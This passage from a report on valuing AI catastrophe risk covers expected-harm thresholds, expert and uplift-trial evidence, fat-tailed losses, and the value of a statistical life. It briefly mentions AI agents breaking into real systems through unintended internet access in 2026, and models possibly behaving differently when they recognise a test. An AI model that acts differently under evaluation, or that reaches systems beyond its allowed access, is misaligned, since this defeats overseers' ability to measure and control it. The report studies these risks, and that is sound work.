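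The model applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would get no better at what they already do. This assumption is less visible but has a larger effect. If existing criminals reached the same success rates in the six most common kinds of attack, the total would be about $164 billion.

Other choices push the estimate up. Anterola and colleagues did not count the ways AI helps defenders, though they acknowledge that defensive tools are probably most advanced against phishing and similar crime. If better defences prevented half of the added harm from unsophisticated attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. They also compared the model with a world without AI, so a company whose rivals already sell similar models could not attribute the whole amount to its own release. But subtracting all the harm the rivals might cause leads to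 the problem with marginal risk described earlier.

The model's main limitation for valuing catastrophic harm internally is that it contains hardly any catastrophes. Its largest loss from one successful attack is $10 billion, and the four most sophisticated kinds of attack together add only $0.25 billion a year. A $5 trillion disaster like the one in the release example would need its own scenario.

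### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues built the model to compare companies' capability thresholds, which describe similar dangers in different words. Once each threshold has an estimate of expected harm, a regulator can ask what a company would have to do to stay below a common limit.

Anterola and colleagues took $1 billion a year as the limit, borrowing the figure from California's SB 53. To bring the baseline estimate of $67.9 billion below that limit, a company would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5% of what public access would allow, or between 0.7% and 7.4% across the baseline's range. They note that SB 53 applies its $1 billion to a single incident, whereas their total consists mostly of small crimes. Such crimes belong in a company's internal value, but a year's worth of phishing isn't a catastrophe as the statute defines it.

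How a company releases a model matters at least as much as what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publishing the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) would double the expected harm of public access to $135.8 billion a year. Adding filters to a public service would instead reduce the harm to $39.3 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to $0.32 billion. If Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview worked that well, they prevented more than $67 billion of expected harm a year. However, the researchers have no measurements to support these reductions and call them targets for an audit to test.

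The proposed minimum standard would require a company to have stronger safeguards once its model could complete the simulated network attack with a fixed amount of computing. It does not use the dollar figures. The rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. This condition is meant to stop a single lucky run from triggering the rule, but one would still be enough, because the lower end of the chosen type of interval is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds.

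### What experts can supply

Most inputs about AI's effect have to come from expert judgement, so the results depend heavily on who gives the estimates and how. In the cyber study, nine security specialists estimated AI's effect in one ransomware scenario, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and a count has no upper limit. Their estimates also diverged more as the test tasks became harder, which is a problem for a company that wants to value the risk from a model more capable than any it has released.

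Because expected harm is an average, one expert's estimate can change it considerably. If eight of nine experts say that a model would prompt 10% more attempts and the ninth says 200%, the average is 31%. In the ransomware example, the added harm rises from $640 million to about $1.15 billion. Using the median instead would ignore the ninth expert, who might be the only one who has understood how easily criminals could automate their attacks.

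To help decide whose ranges to trust, a company can test experts on questions with known answers. An expert is well calibrated if about nine in ten of her 90% ranges contain the true answer. But doing well on last year's ransomware statistics is weak evidence that she can judge attacks nobody has tried. Murray and colleagues found that their nine experts differed greatly in how confident they were about assessing their own uncertainty.

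They also asked language models to play the part of experts, which makes it practical to cover many scenarios. The models' probabilities were close to those of the nine-person human panel, but their estimates of quantities were often lower and their ranges narrower. This agreement does not show that either group is right, and an AI company that used its own model this way would have to consider whether the model was biased about its own dangers.

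### What trials can supply

An uplift trial measures part of AI's effect directly, by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. Such trials matter most for biological weapons, because there is almost no historical data on attacks. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that their frequency is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often such an attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

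A 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans that teams wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic's later trials with experts found that Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, both below the warning level of 2 that the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be noise. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

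Even a precise result would be hard to convert into a probability. A protocol that scores twice as high does not make an attack twice as likely to succeed, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, produce the agent and spread it. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage and a 1% chance of completing the rest, perfect help with planning raises the overall chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. Most of the protection comes from the physical stages, and Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already making some of these easier.

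They concluded that there was too little evidence to set a threshold for biology. A company setting an internal value can't avoid making an estimate in the same way, because leaving biological attacks out of the total would value them at zero.

### What the incidents of 2026 can supply

AI agents reached real systems several times in 2026, so a company can base some estimates on counted incidents. Anthropic's review, for instance, found three break-ins among 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, or about one per 47,000. With only three events, the 95% interval is wide, from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000, and it assumes that the cases are independent, which they probably aren't, because one faulty setup can affect thousands of runs. The rate also comes from tests rather than customers' ordinary use, and it leaves out any break-in that the review missed.

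The incidents are far less informative about the size of losses. None of those described earlier, including the breach at Hugging Face, appears to have cost anything close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold. If one break-in in 10,000 cost $10 billion and the rest cost $100,000 each, the average loss would be about $1.1 million, but a sample of three would almost certainly average $100,000. More data would improve the estimate only slowly, and for some kinds of loss the average may never stabilize.

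A record without disasters is also weak evidence of low risk. The company in the release example breaks even at a 0.08% risk of disaster per release. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that its risk is lower than that, it would need about 3,700 comparable releases without a disaster. No developer will have that many, and each new model differs from the last in the ways that matter most to the risk.

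### Separating the story from the estimate

If there are no large losses on record, estimators have to imagine them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose dividing this work between two groups. One writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe that has not happened, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. A public or private agency then adds these estimates to those for events that have occurred, publishes the result and commissions another scenario.

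Their model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme. It asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with a light wind from the south-west. The insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims. The detail makes losses easier to estimate because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers downwind.

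The exercise did not ask for a probability, though, so it is a precedent only for estimating the size of the loss. Detail makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is practically nil, so underwriters would have to estimate the frequency of all the attacks that the story represents. If two stories represent overlapping sets of attacks, adding their expected losses would count some harm twice.

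Carpenter and colleagues describe the benefit with a formal model in which catastrophes arrive at random. If a type of catastrophe occurs λ times a year and costs ξ on average, its expected yearly loss is λ·ξ. An analyst who relies on past events notices this danger anyway with probability π, and therefore underestimates the loss on average by:

(1 − π)·λ·ξ

For a $5 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a 20% chance that the analyst thinks of it, the shortfall is $4 billion of the $5 billion expected yearly loss. This result is limited because the formula measures the shortfall against the two groups' estimate, which may be wrong. If the underwriters put λ far too high, the analyst who never thought of the disaster could be closer to the truth.

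Whether keeping the groups apart helps depends on how the underwriters respond to exaggeration. If the writers inflate a $500 billion disaster into a $5 trillion one and the underwriters still estimate its frequency at once in 1,000 years, the expected loss rises from $0.5 billion to $5 billion a year. If the underwriters reason that far more would have to go wrong and lower the frequency to once in 10,000 years, the expected loss stays at $0.5 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues show that separation improves the estimate when underwriters lower their frequency estimates enough in response to dramatic stories. Their condition, as printed, requires a negative number to exceed a positive one, so it presumably refers to the size of the reduction. When the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process can make the estimate worse.

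The model assumes that the two groups work independently and does not derive any benefit from that independence. An AI company still has a practical reason to separate them. A team that both writes the scenario and estimates its probability can adjust either one until the launch looks acceptable, or until the safety budget looks too small. Using separate underwriters for the estimate makes this somewhat harder, provided that their pay does not depend on the result. However, the underwriters may come to dismiss every dramatic scenario, which would be hard to correct without real catastrophes to compare with their estimates.

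### Rough numbers and false precision

Koessler and colleagues have doubts about such estimates but still recommend basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. The best reason for using rough numbers is that they can be proven wrong. As Murray and colleagues argue, if a company predicts that a model will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, the company can find out which step was mistaken. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that damage will increase "significantly". Numbers also make disagreements more specific. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may discover, once they give numbers, that they agree about an attack's chance of success but differ a hundredfold about the number of attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also lists finding the main sources of uncertainty and disagreement as a benefit of quantification.

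A figure such as $67.90 billion looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it long after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures in their cyber study. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that precise quantification is not always feasible or appropriate, and describes the British government's National Risk Register as a middle course. The register places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid with broad bands for likelihood and impact. Bands reflect what the estimators know more accurately than an exact figure does, but a company that wants a money value would still have to choose a number within each band, as it would for a rating such as "very low".

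False precision matters most when the decision changes within the plausible range. Anterola and colleagues' estimate for public access, $67.90 billion, stays above their $1 billion limit across the whole interval for the baseline, so its false precision matters little. Their estimate for vetted customers reaches $0.63 billion at the top of that interval, and a modest error in their assumptions about safeguards would put it over the limit.

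The release example is harder. Suppose half of the company's experts put the chance of disaster at 0.02% and the other half at 0.4%. The average is 0.21%, which gives an expected harm of $10.5 billion. That is more than the $4 billion the company would give up by waiting, so it should wait. If the more worried half lowered their estimate to 0.13%, the average would be 0.075% and the expected harm $3.75 billion, so the company should release. The decision therefore depends on the more worried half's estimate, even though both halves are guessing about an event that has never happened.

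## What rare, very large losses do to the estimate

The experts in the release example disagreed about the probability of the disaster, but they all assumed it would cost $5 trillion. In practice, the size of a loss is at least as uncertain as its probability. An AI-assisted attack might cost $1 billion or several thousand times as much, and the company needs an average over the whole range. For some kinds of loss, most of that average comes from losses so large and rare that the historical record may not contain any.

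### Fat tails

A loss distribution has a fat tail if rare, very large losses make up much or most of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Here X is the loss from one incident, m is the smallest loss that counts, and the formula gives the probability that the loss exceeds x. The tail exponent, α, determines how fast that probability falls as x grows, and a lower α means a slower fall, or a fatter tail. A loss above $100 billion is about one thirty-second as likely as one above $10 billion if α is 1.5, a tenth as likely if α is 1, and about a fifth as likely if α is 0.7.

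The average loss is:

E(X) = m + ∫ (m/x)^α dx, from x = m to infinity

The average loss is α·m/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. To see why, suppose m is $1 billion and sort the losses into bands: $1 billion to $10 billion, $10 billion to $100 billion, and so on. If α is 1, each band is a tenth as likely as the one below it but its losses are ten times as large, so every band adds the same $2.3 billion to the average, and there are infinitely many bands. If α is 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below. If α is 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the one below, and the total is $3 billion.

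Past data can mislead even when the average is finite. If α is 1.1, the true average is $11 billion, and about two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of incidents that cost more than $66 billion. A record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average would then be around $3.8 billion. About nine in ten records of 100 incidents would have an average below the true one, and the rest would exceed it, sometimes by a great deal. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports this kind of gap in 2,000 years of wars. Even with casualties limited to the world's population, the average calculated from the fitted tail was considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars.

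When α is 1 or less, a longer record does not improve the estimate. Chen and Wang explain in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) that the recorded average grows without limit as incidents accumulate. If α is 0.7, ten times as many incidents will typically multiply the average by about 2.7. Spreading exposure across independent risks also makes a large loss more likely. With the same α, a company with a half share in each of two independent risks is about 23% more likely to exceed a given large loss than a company with the whole of one. An AI developer therefore can't assume that the risks from several products will average out, as ordinary business losses tend to.

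Carpenter and colleagues assume a finite average loss in the model of imagined catastrophes described earlier, so their formula gives no result when the average is infinite. They do warn against the "Lucretius problem", Taleb's name for treating the worst event so far as the worst possible.

### One example with three tails

Suppose that every incident costs at least $1 billion and that the company counts any loss above $1,000 trillion as exactly $1,000 trillion. This cap, C, is eight or nine times the world's yearly output. It makes the average finite for every α, because the integral now stops at C, a million times m. In billions of dollars, the average loss per incident is:

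- for α = 1.5: 1 + (1 − 1,000,000^−0.5)/0.5 = 1 + 0.999/0.5, or about 3;
- for α = 1: 1 + ln(1,000,000) = 1 + 13.8, or about 15;
- for α = 0.7: 1 + (1,000,000^0.3 − 1)/0.3 = 1 + 62.1/0.3, or about 208.

The average loss with the fattest of the three tails is about 70 times that with the thinnest. But a company that had seen only incidents below $10 billion would struggle to tell which of the three cases it faced.

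| | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents below $10 billion | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Median loss among those incidents | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Average loss among those incidents | $2.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Chance that an incident exceeds $1 trillion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 126 |
| Share of the overall average from the worst 1% of incidents | 21% | 69% | 93% |
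| Overall average loss | $3 billion | $15 billion | $208 billion |

Distinguishing an α of 1 from an α of 0.7 with reasonable confidence would take well over a hundred of these smaller incidents if we used only their sizes. The number of incidents above $10 billion is more informative, but even with the fattest tail, there is about a one in nine chance that none of ten incidents would be that large.

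A company that knows the exact size of every loss can estimate α directly, with a standard error of about α/√n for n incidents. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) uses this formula. With ten incidents and an estimate of 1, the 95% range runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which includes all three exponents. No AI developer has had ten billion-dollar incidents, so developers have to borrow an exponent from another kind of disaster.

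### Exponents from other disasters

Chen and Wang collect estimates from many fields. Studies of cyber losses, probably the closest match to AI misuse, put α between 0.6 and 0.7, as do studies of nuclear accidents. For banks' operational losses, from causes such as fraud and failed systems, the estimates for eight lines of business range from 0.7 to 1.2. Six are below 1, but only two significantly so. Estimates for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5.

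Taken at face value, the cyber figures would put the average in the example at $208 billion or more. But the researchers fitted them to past attacks, and extending the same line to $1,000 trillion assumes that the pattern holds for losses far larger than anyone has seen. It might not, because companies could disconnect their systems during a very large attack, which would make extreme losses less likely, or AI could let one attacker hit everybody at once, which would make them more likely. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, still count such extrapolation among the usable evidence, along with near misses and trends in technology. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills five billion people, and none has happened, so they have no past frequency to start from.

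The record for pandemics goes back much further but leaves the same doubt. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics, starting with the plague of Athens in 429 BC, and concluded that deaths are extremely fat-tailed. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb puts the exponent (α) below 1 and advises against basing decisions on the expected average. Corral reanalysed the same epidemics and found that a power law with an α of 0.34 fitted the largest 43, but that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted all 72 at least as well. His log-normal fit implies an average of about 26 million deaths per epidemic, while the power law implies about 100 million if deaths cannot exceed the world's population.

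Corral also doubts that the list is complete, since the Black Death is its only entry between 735 and 1485. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted each death toll before fitting the tail, to allow for the limit set by world population. The reanalysis shows that this changed even the largest figure by less than 1%, so the data fitted a capped tail and an uncapped one equally well. A company therefore can't infer the right cap from past losses and has to justify it in some other way.

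### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about the same difficulty in climate policy. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption society would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That unit is worth more if the future turns out badly, because people value extra consumption more when they have less. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which Weitzman treats as plausible, an extra unit becomes 10,000 times as valuable if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.

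Weitzman supposes that the growth of consumption follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from a limited number of observations. A careful forecaster averages over all the widths that remain possible, which turns the thin-tailed bell curve into a fat-tailed one. The chance of a disaster then falls only as a power of its severity, while the value of the extra unit rises exponentially. However many observations there are, the exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the amount society should give up is infinite.

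Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He put a floor under consumption to represent the end of civilisation, and set its height using a number like the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one expected death avoided. The dismal theorem is that, for any fixed amount of data, the price of a guaranteed future dollar grows without limit as this number rises. If the number is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending up there adds about $1 to the price, before any discounting. If it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1% and the same chance adds about $100. Weitzman thinks it is optimistic to expect to know this number even to within a factor of ten.

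This problem is separate from the infinite average in the Pareto example, where every lost dollar counted equally. Weitzman's result can hold even when the average money loss is finite, because losses that leave people destitute count for more. A company that values ruin this way would have to choose a tail exponent and a floor, and it could not determine either from its own record of incidents. Weitzman warns that replacing infinity with a large finite number does not solve the problem if that number depends on an arbitrary limit.

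### Nordhaus's reply

In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) agreed that extreme events need careful analysis but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. His earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), sets out his objections in detail.

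Nordhaus objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. He imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. Weitzman's floor on consumption avoids this absurd conclusion, but the answer then depends on where the floor is set.

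Nordhaus also asked whether real tails are fat enough for the theorem to hold. In his simplified version, it holds only if risk aversion exceeds one plus the tail exponent, so an exponent of 3 would require risk aversion of at least 4. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and estimated exponents of 3.7 to 4.5. For falls of more than 70%, however, the estimate was 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. His estimates also appear to use a definition of the exponent under which the "one plus" should be dropped. For the worst falls, risk aversion would then have to exceed only 2.36, which is close to Weitzman's value of 2. These exponents describe falls in national output, so a company could not use them directly in a formula for money losses.

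Nordhaus's point about policy is probably the most useful to a company. The theorem describes how bad the future might be but doesn't include a decision. If no available policy could prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect the choice of policy. Similarly, a company choosing between release dates needs only the difference in expected harm between them, so a catastrophe that is equally likely whichever date it chooses doesn't affect the choice. But safeguards against the largest attacks change the tail itself, so the problem remains when a company values those safeguards.

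Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. His practical advice is fairly compatible with Nordhaus's. Weitzman wants analysts to look very far into the tail, and Nordhaus offers a way to check whether looking further changes the answer. His example is a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners who consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance might keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis, including earthquakes with yearly chances as low as 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. They can stop if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists.

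A company can do the same by raising the cap in the Pareto example. The table gives the average loss per incident.

| Cap | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $2.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $24 billion |
| $10 trillion | $3.0 billion | $10.2 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 trillion | $3.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $103 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $3.0 billion | $14.8 billion | $208 billion |

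If the company would delay a release at any average loss above $5 billion, the decision depends on the exponent but not on the cap. If it would delay only above $40 billion, the cap also affects the decision when α is 0.7, so the company needs to defend its choice of cap.

### Caps and averages of the worst cases

A company that sets an explicit cap on losses can at least show people the assumption behind its figure. The cap ignores differences between outcomes above it, so a company with a cap of $1,000 trillion would treat the loss of civilisation and a loss ten times worse as equal. Choosing the cap is partly a moral question, because it depends on how the company values deaths and the end of civilisation. Chen and Wang caution that bounding such models can give varying or even misleading results.

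The simplest way to game a cap is to lower it. If the company in the release example set the cap at its own worth of $1.4 trillion, the average for an α of 0.7 would fall from $208 billion to $27 billion. This choice would reintroduce the judgment-proof problem, because the estimate would ignore the part of any loss that exceeds the company's worth. A less obvious method is to leave out losses above the cap instead of counting them at the cap. With the cap still at $1,000 trillion, this would cut the average from $208 billion to $145 billion, even though only about one incident in 16,000 causes a loss that large.

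Banks and insurers often use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% (or some other share) of cases. It shows the size of the tail to a board that might otherwise see only a reassuring median. In the example, it is about $64 billion when α is 1.5, $1 trillion when α is 1 and $19 trillion when α is 0.7. These figures still depend on the cap. Without one, expected shortfall is infinite whenever the ordinary average is. Value at risk, the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed, is always finite, but only because it does not depend on how bad the remaining 1% are.

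Expected shortfall ignores all but the worst 1% of cases, so a safeguard that prevented thousands of ordinary frauds might appear worthless. It also depends on what counts as a case. If the safety team starts logging nine trivial incidents for every serious one, the worst 1% of the log becomes the worst 10% of serious incidents. Expected shortfall for an α of 0.7 then drops from $19 trillion to $2 trillion, although nothing has become safer.

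### Probability limits and robust choices

A company can avoid valuing the worst outcomes by limiting the probability of catastrophe instead. It might require that each release have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a loss above $1 trillion. This limit is easy to explain and needs no cap, but the company must still estimate the exponent, α. The limit allows a 10% chance of an incident if α is 1, but only about 1.3% if α is 0.7.

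The limit does not account for how far a loss goes beyond the $1 trillion line. At a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000, and with the earlier cap, expected harm from losses above the line is $0.3 billion if α is 1.5 and $2.4 billion if α is 0.7, yet the limit permits both. Like any threshold, it also leaves out the risk that remains below it. A company can get round the limit by dividing one large release into ten small ones, each just within the limit, for a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000. A yearly limit covering all the company's models would prevent this.

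A company can look for the option that does reasonably well across several plausible tails instead of settling on one exponent. Suppose it can release a model to everyone, release it only to vetted customers and forgo $1 billion in profit, or wait and forgo $4 billion. The chance of an incident is 5% for the full release, 1% for the limited one and zero if it waits. The table shows forgone profit plus expected harm, in billions of dollars.

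| Option | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.15 | 0.74 | 10.4 | 100 |
| Release to vetted customers | 1.03 | 1.15 | 3.1 | 21 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

One robust rule is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case cost. Another is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much more an option costs than the best option for the same tail. If the company considers only exponents of 0.7 and above, both rules select release to vetted customers, so it can decide without agreeing on α. That option costs at most $3.1 billion, and its regret is at most $0.9 billion, compared with $7.3 billion for a full release and $3.9 billion for waiting.

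These rules ignore how plausible each tail is, so one far-fetched tail can determine the choice. Adding a tail with an exponent (α) of 0.5 to the list makes waiting the best choice under both rules. Removing every exponent below 1 makes a full release the best choice, which gives a team that wants to launch an obvious way to manipulate the result. The company can make this harder by having people outside the launch team fix the list before anyone has worked out which option is best under each tail. Those people would still have to decide the lowest exponent to include. An exponent of 0.5 looks extreme compared with the estimates for cyber losses, but Corral's power-law fit for epidemics has an even lower one.

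## Putting a money value on deaths and on the loss of a civilisation

The earlier examples stated losses in dollars, but the worst AI disasters would be terrible mainly because people would die. A company that caps losses at $1,000 trillion also limits how many deaths it will count, and it needs a money value for a death to work out that limit.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments need such a value when they decide whether a safer road is worth its cost, and they use the value of a statistical life (VSL). The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains it with a group of 100,000 people. On average, each would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death:

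VSL = payment per person ÷ cut in each person's risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

This is not what anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

Economists estimate the payment from surveys or from behaviour. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for an extra $1,420 a year in pay, the implied VSL is $14.2 million. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind and European agencies on surveys. Workers may misjudge their risks, though, and people answering a survey don't have to pay the amounts they state.

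The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, figures updated March 2026) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central value of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Officials disagree about whether some deaths should count for more. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had doubled the value for children (Federal Register, 2026).

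### A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths

Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills one million people.

expected deaths = 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100

expected harm = 100 × $14.2 million = $1.42 billion

The expected harm is $660 million with the health department's low value and $2.15 billion with its high value. If the risk is spread evenly over the world's 8.2 billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 82 million, and the $1.42 billion comes to 17 cents per person.

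If this were the only danger, the company in the release example would launch, because waiting would cost it $4 billion, which is more than the expected loss from the disaster. It would wait if the chance of the disaster were above about 1 in 3,500. The disaster would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. At this VSL, paying for about 99,000 deaths would use up the company's entire value, so further deaths would cost it nothing.

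Injuries and property damage are added to the value of the deaths, but that value already includes most of the victims' lost earnings, because people presumably consider their future income when they decide what to pay for safety.

The $14.2 million figure is American, but most of the victims might live elsewhere. The health department assumes the VSL rises in proportion to income over time. If a company applied the same proportion across countries, a death in a country with a tenth of American income would be valued at $1.42 million. The usual argument for a lower value in poorer countries is that poor people should not have to buy more safety than they want. That argument is weak when an AI company would pay for the safety, so a single value for everyone seems easier to defend.

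### When everyone may die together

At $14.2 million per death, the $1,000 trillion cap equals about 70 million deaths. A company that used both numbers would treat the death of 70 million people and the death of everyone as equally bad. Without the cap, the death of all 8.2 billion people comes to about $116,000 trillion, roughly a thousand years of world output.

The VSL is a rate for small risks, so it does not imply that anybody would pay that amount, and nobody could. The EPA describes regulations that typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. Someone who pays $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have the $1.42 million that the same rate implies for a 1 in 10 risk. The method therefore gives a meaningful answer for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction but not for a 10% chance.

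Even when the risk is small, multiplying the VSL by the number of people probably gives too low a value, because it counts only what individuals would pay for their own safety. A hundred scattered deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths in one disaster both come to $1.42 billion, but the disaster could also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors depend on. Extinction would end every language and institution and prevent all later generations, and workers' wages don't reflect those losses. The EPA also notes that people often pay more for a reduction in risk that protects others as well as themselves.

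Even with that low figure, waiting would be worth the $4 billion, or 49 cents per person, if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 29 million. No expert can tell a 1 in 10 million chance from a 1 in 100 million chance, so the VSL cannot settle the decision by itself. The company would also have to count any deaths caused by waiting. If a three-month delay held up a medical advance that would have saved 300 lives, those deaths would add about $4.3 billion to the cost of waiting.

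### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), mostly by limiting their own activity. Many experts think the risk of extinction from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model he built with two colleagues suggested that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

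In his model of AI risk, a typical person with income y chooses how much to spend on safety, x, to maximise:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of life if humanity survives, and β is a discount for the delay. Spending reduces the risk as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the share of it that spending can remove is φ, and α measures how well the spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, φ is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The baseline also sets the value of a life at $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

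| Case | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

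Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion, so the baseline comes to about $4.9 trillion a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40%. The equations in this version, from March 2025, appear to compare the effect of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If the cost also runs for ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and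 the best amount to spend is zero.

If safety were cheaper, so that a tenth of a year's GDP could remove half of the removable risk, the best amount to spend would be about 2% of GDP a year. If safety were not cheaper but one future generation were counted, it would be a little under 3%. Jones's conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is usually justified may therefore still hold, but it depends heavily on what safety spending can achieve. An AI company may know more about that than a government does. In the earlier example of spending on safeguards, $1 billion halved the risk, whereas Jones's baseline assumes that halving just the removable part takes a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion.

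### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. They calculate from published estimates that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of precautions, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new germs, and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

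A catastrophe that killed five billion of nine billion people would kill about 55% of Americans, so the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley deliberately use a low VSL and a high discount rate, and assume that the whole benefit comes after ten years:

181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

People already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, so the benefits to them alone are worth $517 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

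The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by imagining many versions of the present world that fit the evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package would fail the test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

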